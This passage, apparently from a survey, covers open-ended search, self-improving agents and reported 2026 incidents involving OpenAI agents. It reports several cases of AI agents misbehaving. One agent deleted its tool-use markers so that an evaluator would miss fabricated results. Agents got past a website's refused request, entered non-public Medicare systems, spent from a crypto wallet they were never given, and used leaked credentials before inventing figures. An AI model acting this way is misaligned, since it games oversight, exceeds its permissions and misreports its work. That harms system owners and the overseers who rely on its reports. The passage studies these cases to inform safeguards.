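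The Go players are a counterexample to the idea that learning from AI makes everyone alike. The novelty measure compares each game with all earlier ones, so if every player had copied the same new opening, it would have counted as new only once. Mixed groups of people and Gemini 2.5 agents also did well in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), finding high-value solutions faster than groups of only people or only AI agents. The experiment measured the quality of the solutions, and a group can find a good solution quickly without producing varied ones.

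### Fixation and choice overload

AI suggestions can also narrow the range of ideas people consider. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Qin and colleagues (2025) in which writers who consulted a language model before thinking for themselves converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards did not. This seems to favour late access, though even the late group got the suggestions before having to choose among their ideas. The two findings are compatible if people first write down their own ideas, then ask the AI for more, then compare them all. That order would also preserve the ideas that the early-access teams never wrote down.

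Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, describe a similar trade-off from an experiment on choosing investment funds. One AI tool recommended funds straight away. The other first asked people to describe their own plan and then commented on it. People found the first tool gave them more new ideas, but early recommendations can anchor their thinking. With the second tool, they diversified their investments slightly better and made fewer trades, although some found it hard to take in advice that conflicted with a plan they had already settled on. Participants were evenly split on which tool they preferred. Zhang and Reicherts think help is most useful when a person has a rough idea but is still weighing its pros and cons.

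Choice overload is the finding that extra alternatives can make people choose worse or put them off choosing at all. It does not appear to have harmed the design teams, since those with about 20 ideas cut them to fewer than three proposals and got the highest ratings. At half a minute each, though, comparing 20 ideas takes 10 of the 15 minutes available for selection, and comparing 200 would take 100 minutes. A team with that many suggestions needs a way to shorten the list first. The ten language models that judged this experiment missed the difference in quality that the experts saw, so another language model may not be a reliable way to do it.

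## Open-ended search, where novelty is an aim in itself

In open-ended search, variety is an aim in itself, whereas the design teams wanted varied ideas because one of them might turn out to be the best. The search keeps producing new results without an end goal fixed in advance. The approach comes from artificial life, a field that uses simulated worlds to study how evolution keeps producing new things. Researchers now also use it to develop algorithms and AI agents.

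### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To get out, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if rewarding progress leads the search into a dead end.

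Their alternative, novelty search, rewards behaviour for being different from earlier behaviour. They used it to evolve small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze:

1. The program runs each network and records where the robot stops.
2. It compares this point with those of the current population and with an archive of past behaviours that were very unusual when they first appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest points, ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where x is the new point and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours.
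3. If the score is above a threshold, the new behaviour joins the archive.
4. The program copies and alters the highest-scoring networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections, and repeats the process.

The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop.

Suppose the goal is 10 metres down a corridor, behind a wall, and earlier robots stopped after 7, 8 and 9 metres. With k = 2 and the squared distances used in the maze experiment, another robot that stops at 9 metres has a novelty score of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. A robot that stops at 2 metres scores (25 + 36)/2 = 30.5. Scoring by closeness to the goal would rank the first robot higher, but the second is more useful if the way round the wall starts near the 2-metre mark.

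The table compares the two kinds of reward. The last two mazes come from *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), which repeated the comparison on harder problems.

| Maze | Solved when rewarding closeness to the goal | Solved when rewarding novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
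| Very hard | 0 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Extremely hard | 0 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for the goal-based search. In the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley also tried choosing networks at random, which succeeded in 4 of 40 runs, so distance to the goal was no better a guide than chance.

Novelty search did badly in a maze without outer walls, because a robot could score well by stopping anywhere in the empty space outside. The method works best when the range of possible behaviors is limited. It also depends on the designer choosing a good measure of how behaviors differ. When the program compared robots only by their distance from the goal, it solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots in very different places as the same.

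A later system called POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) also invents the problems. It pairs simulated agents with obstacle courses and makes small changes to the courses. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that POET looks for courses that some agents handle much better than others, and sometimes moves an agent from one course to another. Agents trained this way can eventually solve courses they could not have learned by practising on them directly. But the novelty runs out once the agents can handle every terrain the system can generate.

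### A definition that includes unpredictability

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in terms of an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a later product that is harder to predict. Formally, for every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has a higher expected ℓ(t, T′) than ℓ(t, T).
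- **Learnability:** seeing more of the earlier products always makes a given product easier to predict. Formally, the expected ℓ(t′, T) is lower than ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because a viewer who has learned what the noise is like has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it fails the second, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on who is watching. A series of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from it and an alien with far more knowledge may find nothing new in it. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, because its successive versions played moves that experts did not expect but could learn from.

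Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that unpredictability follows from the novelty condition. Suppose the error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products is ℓ(t, T) = T − t, which meets both conditions. An inspector who approves a system after seeing 10 products has an error of 10 for product 20 and 90 for product 100. A colleague who has studied the first 99 has an error of only 1 for product 100. Approval based on early products is therefore less and less informative about later ones, but someone who continues to study the system can keep up with it.

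The definition does not require large surprises, since an error of 1 − t/T also meets both conditions and never rises above 1. A product's safety can also be easy to predict even when its details are hard to predict. For example, nobody knows which proof a mathematical system will find next, but any proof that Lean accepts will be valid.

### AlphaEvolve: free generation and a strict test

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. The user provides a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each program and scores the result. AlphaEvolve repeatedly takes some of the better programs from its database and asks the language models to change them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones that work correctly go into the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve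 to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system keeps its programs varied, for example by considering their length and complexity as well as their scores.

Novelty is therefore a means to a higher score, but variety still matters. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that using only the most capable models sometimes gave worse results than including some cheaper ones. They suggest that the cheaper models' ideas are generally worse but more varied.

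Researchers tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. To find a good mathematical object, such as a dense packing of shapes, they usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for one. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow request to a language model could therefore lead to millions of quick attempts. The system matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several.

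AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the record for general number systems had been 49 since 1969. That is only 2% fewer, but the method also works on matrices divided into blocks, so the reduction grows with size. For 16×16 matrices, it needs 48² = 2,304 multiplications instead of 49² = 2,401, or 4% fewer.

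The practical gains include a scheduling method that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to Google Cloud. Google DeepMind's one-year review, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that FM Logistic improved its routing efficiency by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. In work on electricity grids, AlphaEvolve increased how often a neural network found a workable power flow, from 14% of cases to over 88%.

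AlphaEvolve does less well when the score does not rise smoothly towards a good answer, the same difficulty the goal-based search had in the maze. It also depends heavily on the evaluator. If a curve must stay above zero and the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points, a program could pass with a curve that dips below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues needed no more than a few hours, on average, to prepare a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Writing a test is probably much quicker than finding out what it should have included.

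In one case, Georgiev and colleagues added stronger checks after the search. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a geometry problem, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third translated the proof into Lean.

Similar systems are now widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025, updated 2026).

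### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve does not change its own search procedure. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that edits the code of a programming agent, and the improved agent then makes the next edits. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they test each change instead.

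The system starts with an archive containing one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent tries 10 tasks, then more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The underlying language model stays the same.

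After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts and choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Two comparisons help explain the gains. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench includes two drops in performance, so a search that accepted only improvements would have abandoned that line.

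The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the search, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. Separate tests like this matter because scores from the search itself can be inflated. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38%, more than 7 points above its score on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. This looks like the optimizer's curse, since chance typically shifts a score on 50 tasks by 6 or 7 points. The agents may also have adapted to those tasks.

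The language model sometimes wrote out fake results from tools it had not run, such as a list of tests that had all passed. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever it really used a tool, and the evaluator looked for copies of those markers in the model's own text, which would indicate a fake. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another failed to solve it but got a perfect score after only two modifications. One of these removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the evaluator had nothing to find. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the evaluator's code from the agents, and they report that such tricks were more common when the code was visible.

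A flaw of this kind can matter more here than in AlphaEvolve, because a flawed agent may write its successors. Zhang and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over many generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive lets people trace and reverse every change.

Several newer systems build on this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the approach beyond programming and makes the procedure for generating new agents editable too. This could speed up improvement, but it leaves fewer parts of the system as the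 designers wrote them.

### Control and creativity

In open-ended search, designers influence the results only indirectly. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain this by distinguishing what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward what they want directly, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, the reward reflects their guess about which conditions will produce something valuable.

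Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which they analyse as if its aim had been to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution favours survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who want sex but use birth control. They think much of what is good in human life, such as justice and creativity, exists because people pursue more than reproduction. A designer of open-ended search might therefore want agents to outgrow the incentives that shaped them. Much alignment research tries to prevent this, because an agent that departs from its intended goal may end up with a worse one.

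Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, which leads to many discoveries, possibly including new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and share, which is safer but may slow progress badly. The evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments, such as running an open-ended search for a while, then continuing it in several copies with different random choices to see how far the results diverge.

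Sheth and colleagues go further and argue that open-ended systems need their own safety methods. A system's goals can change as it develops, so a test it passed early may no longer apply. Components that are safe on their own can also cause harm when combined. Sheth and colleagues suggest checking new products in layers, where a monitor that uses little compute passes doubtful cases to judges that use more. They also suggest limiting how complex the products may become, so that people can still evaluate them.

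They also argue that a system can have at most two of safety, speed and novelty. They support this with examples, such as drug discovery, where careful testing takes time, but they don't prove it. AlphaEvolve's matrix method looks like a counterexample, because it was new and anyone can check it quickly by algebra. The trade-off probably depends on how long a product takes to check and how much harm a wrong one could do.

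Their more recent paper, *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), applies the argument to agents that change themselves or work on discoveries for long periods. It argues that researchers should deal with the risks before anyone deploys such agents on a large scale. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's summary, *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, the paper also acknowledges that tight limits may remove the creativity that makes open-ended AI valuable.

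### The case for open-ended search

This drawback is central for defenders of open-ended search. Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. A model trained on fixed data cannot keep surprising an observer who has learned what the data are like. They also doubt that people could collect data that would teach a model to make discoveries, because people rarely record how they arrived at new ideas. In their view, a system has to propose ideas, test them and build on the results. If they are right, a rule against unpredictable products would exclude the discoveries people want.

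The maze results support part of this argument, since they show that pursuing a goal directly can fail almost every time. But some discoveries do come from pursuing a goal. AlphaEvolve improved on known results by optimizing a score, and OpenAI's model solved ten long-standing mathematical problems.

Limits also don't always make a search less creative. The outer walls of the hard maze helped novelty search by keeping it from collecting endless differences unrelated to the maze. But a wall across the only route to the goal would have made success impossible, and a designer who doesn't know the route can't be sure of leaving it open. Sheth and colleagues similarly argue that rules can close off part of a search and leave it open-ended elsewhere.

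Hughes and colleagues want work on safety and open-endedness to proceed together. They point out that a system whose products people cannot understand is no longer open-ended for those people. They do not share others' view that safety work can wait because today's open-ended systems are too weak to do much harm, or that it is futile because the systems are uncontrollable. They disagree with the 2026 position paper mainly about emphasis and timing, since both treat safety as part of building a useful system.

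### Which dangers come from novelty itself

The agent that removed the markers exploited a weak judge, which can also happen in best-of-n sampling, where novelty is not an aim. Novelty can make the problem worse, but a better judge would have caught the trick. For example, a test could have made the model use a tool and compared its report with the tool's actual output. That test would not have depended on markers that the agent could remove.

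Some dangers would remain even if a judge measured performance perfectly. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that makes scientific discoveries, including a recipe for a dangerous virus. The recipe could be correct, and the system might never act outside its computer, but someone could still use the recipe. A search for a better battery could also turn up something dangerous, but its goal gives people some idea of what to screen for. An open-ended search gives them less warning. This danger comes from novelty itself, which also makes an early safety test less useful as the search continues.

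Acting in the world adds the risk of irreversible damage. Google can reverse a change to its scheduling software, but AlphaEvolve also proposed an unusual circuit that Google DeepMind built into its next generation of AI chips. A mistake in a manufactured chip is much harder to correct, so the design has to be checked before the chip is made.

Novelty search scores a behaviour only after trying it, which makes dangerous behaviours difficult to avoid. Lehman and Stanley used the method to teach a simulated two-legged robot to walk, and early on it would reward the robot for falling over in a new way. This is harmless in a simulation, but a real robot could break, and even a perfect judge would be too late to prevent the fall. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing whether a search can find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The search would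 have to predict crashes, but it would have the least experience to go on for the newest behaviours.

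## Language-model agents that add to their own tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code in a search that researchers set up for that purpose. Other language-model agents add tools during ordinary tasks and keep them for later. The tools they can add depend on the kinds of action they can already take.

### From function calls to operating a computer

A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. Early agents could do little more than fill in the inputs of functions that a programmer had written for them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) compares this with later forms of action.

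| Form of action | What the agent can do | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | Use functions that someone has defined | The narrow scope makes it safer | Rigid formats, and results do not carry over between calls |
| Code | Write and run programs | Loops, conditions and stored results | Programs crash, and need a secure place to run |
| Agent-computer interface | Use a simplified set of commands, for example to edit files | Takes up little of the text the model can process at once | Someone has to design and maintain it |
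| Computer use | Read screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard | Works with almost any program | Slow, easily confused, and exposed to malicious instructions on the screen |

A delivery agent whose only function returns the travel time for a listed route can only choose among those routes. If it can write code and download a street map, it can work out an unlisted route through the industrial estate. If it can also operate a browser, it can open an account with a drone company and place an order, even though nobody wrote a function for drones.

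An agent that can run code can already perform nearly any computation, so saving a new tool rarely lets it do something it couldn't do before. The tool turns a long sequence of steps, which the agent might not have found again, into a single step. The firm limits on what the agent can do are its permissions, such as the files, networks and accounts it can reach.

### How quickly agents are gaining freedom to act

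Stein's study found that agents increasingly use tools for acting, and it also measured how restricted those actions are. It covers tools that developers publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to data and software. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act. By contrast, 95% of the downloaded tools that only read data worked in a restricted setting, such as a single database. So agents mostly gain the ability to act where nobody has listed the possible actions beforehand.

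The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Over the same period, the number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578, and the share of new servers with signs of AI help in their code rose from 6% to 62%. The true share is probably higher, because Stein counted only clearly labelled traces of AI. But people may have planned most of these tools and asked an AI to write them, so the figure doesn't show that agents are adding to their own tools unprompted.

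The direction of these trends is more certain than their size. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, though some downloaded tools may never run. Stein also notes that this kind of monitoring will stop working if agents build tools as needed, because those tools won't appear in a public registry.

### Voyager and its library of skills

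*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent of this kind. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and make things from them. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current abilities, with the aim of discovering as many different things as possible. Wang and colleagues compare this to novelty search. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, corrects it using error messages and feedback from the game, and checks whether the task is complete. The agent saves each program that works with a description, and looks it up when a later task seems related. New programs can call old ones, so a program for making a pickaxe can use an earlier one for collecting wood.

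In 160 rounds, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier agent in the comparison. It reached some toolmaking milestones up to 15.3 times faster. Without its library of saved programs, its progress levelled off in the later rounds. Testing new programs is easy and safe in Minecraft, because the game shows whether the player now has, say, a pickaxe, and a failed program does no harm outside the game.

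### LAGO: creating a sub-agent when none is suitable

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LAGO*, apply the same idea to tasks such as fixing software, but their system saves whole sub-agents instead of programs. (They call these "options", in the technical sense from reinforcement learning.) A language model acts as coordinator:

1. The coordinator divides a task into smaller ones. If a program misreads dates, these might be to find the faulty code, correct it and run the tests.
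2. For each of these, it searches the library for a suitable sub-agent.
3. If there isn't one, it creates one by writing a specification. This sets out the sub-agent's role, goal, permitted tools, inputs and outputs, and a limit on how long it can run. The coordinator can also create a new sub-agent if existing ones keep failing in the same way.
4. The sub-agent works until it finishes, fails or reaches its limit. A verifier then scores the result.
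5. The new sub-agent joins the library if v ≥ θ₁ and n ≥ θ₂, where v is the verifier's score, n measures how much the sub-agent differs from those already in the library, and θ₁ and θ₂ are thresholds.
6. From time to time, LAGO merges similar sub-agents and removes those that it rarely uses or that fail repeat tests.

The novelty threshold keeps the library small so that the coordinator can find suitable sub-agents, which is a different purpose than it has in open-ended search. If a new sub-agent does its job well but closely resembles an existing one, LAGO uses its result and then discards the sub-agent. LAGO's formal objective also subtracts a fixed penalty for every sub-agent in the library, so each one has to improve later results by more than this penalty to be worth keeping.

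In one run of 150 tasks, LAGO created 51 sub-agents and reused existing ones 276 times. Its library held about 80 sub-agents after an initial clean-up and grew only to 86.

Wu and colleagues compared LAGO with two systems that have no growing library, using the same language model and 150 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. LAGO solved about 60%, Terminus 2 solved 57%, and the simpler mini-SWE-agent solved 49%. (The paper gives LAGO's score as 60.3%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 150.) Each score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so LAGO's lead over Terminus 2 could easily be chance. The other two systems were also limited to less text at a time than usual. With their usual limit, they have scored between 59.8% and 61.6% using this model, about the same as LAGO.

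In a separate test of the library on 50 tasks, LAGO solved 30 with the library and 24 without it. It solved 28 when the researchers shuffled the content that reused sub-agents supplied. The small drop from 30 to 28 suggests that the library's main benefit isn't its specific knowledge, but differences of this size on 50 tasks are weak evidence either way.

The coordinator's ability seems to matter more. On a harder set of software problems, LAGO solved 50% of tasks when DeepSeek-V3.2 ran both the coordinator and the sub-agents, compared with 34% for a single DeepSeek agent. When a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, ran the coordinator and DeepSeek still ran the sub-agents, LAGO solved only 34%. A good library is of little use if a weak coordinator divides the task badly or fails to recognise which sub-agent it needs.

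### Removing tools as well as adding them

A large set of tools can also make an agent worse. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter model access to every tool in a collection. As the collection grew from 30 to 240 tools, the model's accuracy on the same tasks fell to 34.5%. When the model received only a small selection suited to the type of task, accuracy stayed at 53.8% or above.

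Their method selects tools by how much the model relied on them in earlier answers. It removes a tool's output from the record, keeps the answer fixed, and scores the tool by the drop in the average log-probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens (short pieces of text). If the typical probability of a token falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the tool scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, or about 0.69. If it stays at 0.8, the tool scores zero and is a good candidate for removal. The score does not depend on whether the answer was right, so a tool that leads the model to a wrong answer can also score well. In one test with 15 tools, the method kept between three and seven on average and improved all eight models, by 3.8 to 25 percentage points. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and more capable models may handle a long list of tools better.

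*AnyAct* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deals with tools that stop working. At the start of a task, it selects a limited number of existing tools rather than building new ones, and it can always fall back on typed commands or the mouse and keyboard. It ranks tools by their relevance to the task multiplied by a reliability score. This score starts at 1 and can fall after enough calls, based on the share of recent calls that succeeded, with an extra penalty for several failures in a row.

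Suppose the score starts to fall when the success rate drops below 50%, and can go no lower than 0.1. A tool that worked in 25% of recent calls then has a base score of 1 − 0.9 × (0.25/0.5) = 0.55. If its last four calls failed, and each consecutive failure after the second subtracts 0.1, its reliability is 0.35. Multiplying by a relevance of 0.9 gives a final score of about 0.32, which ranks it below a fully reliable tool with a relevance of 0.5, whose final score is 0.5.

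In one case, a web search tool failed in all 38 calls because the search service was limiting its use. The tool initially ranked first for a question about AI news but later fell to 18th. AnyAct was selecting only 15 tools, so the agent turned to news sites instead. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on LiveMCPBench, a test with 527 tools. The baseline agent uses a different method to find tools and keeps no record of their reliability.

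| Model | Baseline | AnyAct without reliability scores | AnyAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 75% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 58% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 59% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 66% | 77% |

These gains are much larger than LAGO's, but the two systems were tested on different benchmarks, so the results don't show that removing bad tools is more useful than creating new ones. AnyAct also collected its reliability records on the same benchmark used to evaluate it, and would have none for a new set of tools. In a second test, on office and media software, AnyAct solved 77% of 198 tasks, compared with 72% for the next best system. But Xu and colleagues had written 122 tools for the seven programs in that test, which probably accounts for some of the lead.

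Demotion also has a drawback. With three of the four models, AnyAct failed some tasks that it had solved before it began to demote tools. Xu and colleagues think this happened when an unreliable tool was the only one that could do the job. The minimum score is meant to let a tool recover once it works again, but the agent no longer calls a tool that has dropped off the list, so the tool's score can't rise. Occasional test calls would solve this, though some of them would fail.

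### When a tool works but does harm

Neither system checks whether a tool does something it shouldn't. LAGO's verifier checks whether the result is valid and in the right format, and whether the tool stayed within its execution limits. AnyAct counts a call as successful if the software reports that it ran properly. Suppose a user wants to share a poster, so an agent writes a tool that uploads a file and returns a public link. If the agent later uses that tool to send a confidential report to three board members, the tool will run correctly but put the report on the open web.

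Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) study such problems in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to its own model, memory, tools or workflow lead to harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Agents that created tools and then reused them behaved unsafely in about 65% of test cases. The researchers designed these cases to contain risks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use. It suggests, though, that agents often fail to reconsider a tool when the circumstances change.

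In one experiment, a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, built up a memory of its earlier work, while the model itself stayed the same. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before it had this memory and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A record full of completed tasks may make an agent more likely to complete the next one. In another example, a customer service agent whose memory links refunds to good ratings starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for them.

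In a shared library, such a fault can affect every later task that uses the tool. LAGO's design would help people trace the damage, since it records the instructions, tools and model version behind each sub-agent. To prevent the damage, an agent would have to recheck a tool for each new use, at least when the tool sends, publishes, pays for or deletes something.

### Incidents at OpenAI in 2026

Agents with general-purpose tools can also do harm without saving anything in a library. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting cases in which its models did things their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counts 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May and June. OpenAI decides which cases to publish and does not give the total number of tasks, so readers can't calculate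 a rate from the count.

The best-known case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to the scheme's statistics portal during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent opened non-public files as well as public ones. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's account, reports that the agent reached four government systems in all.

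OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public inbox. Government staff read the email the next day but took another four days to alert the country's cyber-security agency. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

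In a second case from June, an internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds during a research task, from a government website that OpenAI has not named. The site refused the model's first request, and the model found a way past the access controls. Whether this was ethical came up several times in the model's written reasoning, but it carried on. An automated grader then marked some of the model's answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag how the model had obtained the data.

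In the third case, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment to complete a task during testing, using a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its reasoning, the model again questioned whether it had permission. It then treated the money as "effectively abandoned", on the grounds that the wallet's details were public and anyone could have taken the funds. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

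### Wanted search, missing limit or misread instruction

All three agents were pursuing the goals they had been given, and people want a research agent to look for other sources and methods. In the hospital case, that search was no longer wanted once the website refused the request. The model is unlikely to have misread an instruction, because the refusal was clear and the model raised the ethical problem in its own reasoning. (Written reasoning does not fully record what determines a model's behaviour, but it does show that the question came up.) OpenAI lacked a limit that would have stopped the model from acting after the refusal.

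OpenAI described the model as "highly persistent" and responded to the incident by strengthening its security controls, blocking access to the live internet during training and evaluation, improving its grading, and extending its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation. These measures address two possible causes, missing limits and poor grading. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested a similar cause for an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the grader misses an agent's cheating, it rewards the result, and training makes cheating more likely. The mixed marks in the hospital case fit this account, though they don't prove that earlier training had rewarded such behaviour.

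In the Medicare case, too, a limit was missing. An agent on a research task was able to enter non-public parts of a government system, and nobody noticed for about two months. Less is known about this agent's reasoning, so it is harder to say whether it mistook the files for public ones.

The wallet case comes closest to a misunderstanding, because the model assumed that it could use the wallet since anyone could access it. But its instructions gave no basis for that assumption, which the model had already identified as uncertain. Asking the testers would have settled the matter. A rule requiring an agent to ask before spending money from an account it hasn't been given would have prevented the payment while still letting the model look for other ways to do the task.

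*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which the search failed. A model had to answer a routine question about earnings in a California county. It found exposed login details and used them without permission, but still could not find the figures and made some up. Like a robot facing a MacGyver problem, it could not tell whether an action was missing or the goal was out of reach. An agent in that position needs to be able to report that it found no answer. A grader that gives such a report no credit encourages the agent to do something else, such as making up an answer.

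Cutting off internet access prevents similar incidents in training, but a research agent in ordinary use needs the internet to do its work. For agents in use, OpenAI and other developers have to restrict particular actions instead, which requires a way to identify the dangerous ones before the agent tries them.

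## Exploring only where safety can be shown

An agent that learns by trial and error has to take a dangerous action to find out that it is dangerous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell them apart beforehand, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

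Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Without that assumption, the agent needs a way to learn about untried actions other than by trying them. It could infer their safety from similar actions it has already tried, or leave them to someone who knows more.

### Safety, reachability and return

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) takes the first approach. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, guides an agent such as a rover through unfamiliar ground. Each state s has a safety score r(s), and the agent must never enter a state that scores below a threshold h. The agent knows where every action leads but not which states are safe. It can measure the score of a state it visits, with some error. It starts from a safe set, a few states that its designers know to be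 safe.

SafeMDP predicts the other scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each unvisited state an estimate and a margin of error. The margin is narrow near measured states and wide further away. The method also assumes a limit, L, on how much the score can change per unit of distance. If l(s′) is the lowest plausible score of a state s′, then any state at distance d from it is safe as long as

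l(s′) − L × d ≥ h.

The agent may enter a new state only if it meets three conditions:

- **Safety:** the inequality holds for some s′ in the current safe set.
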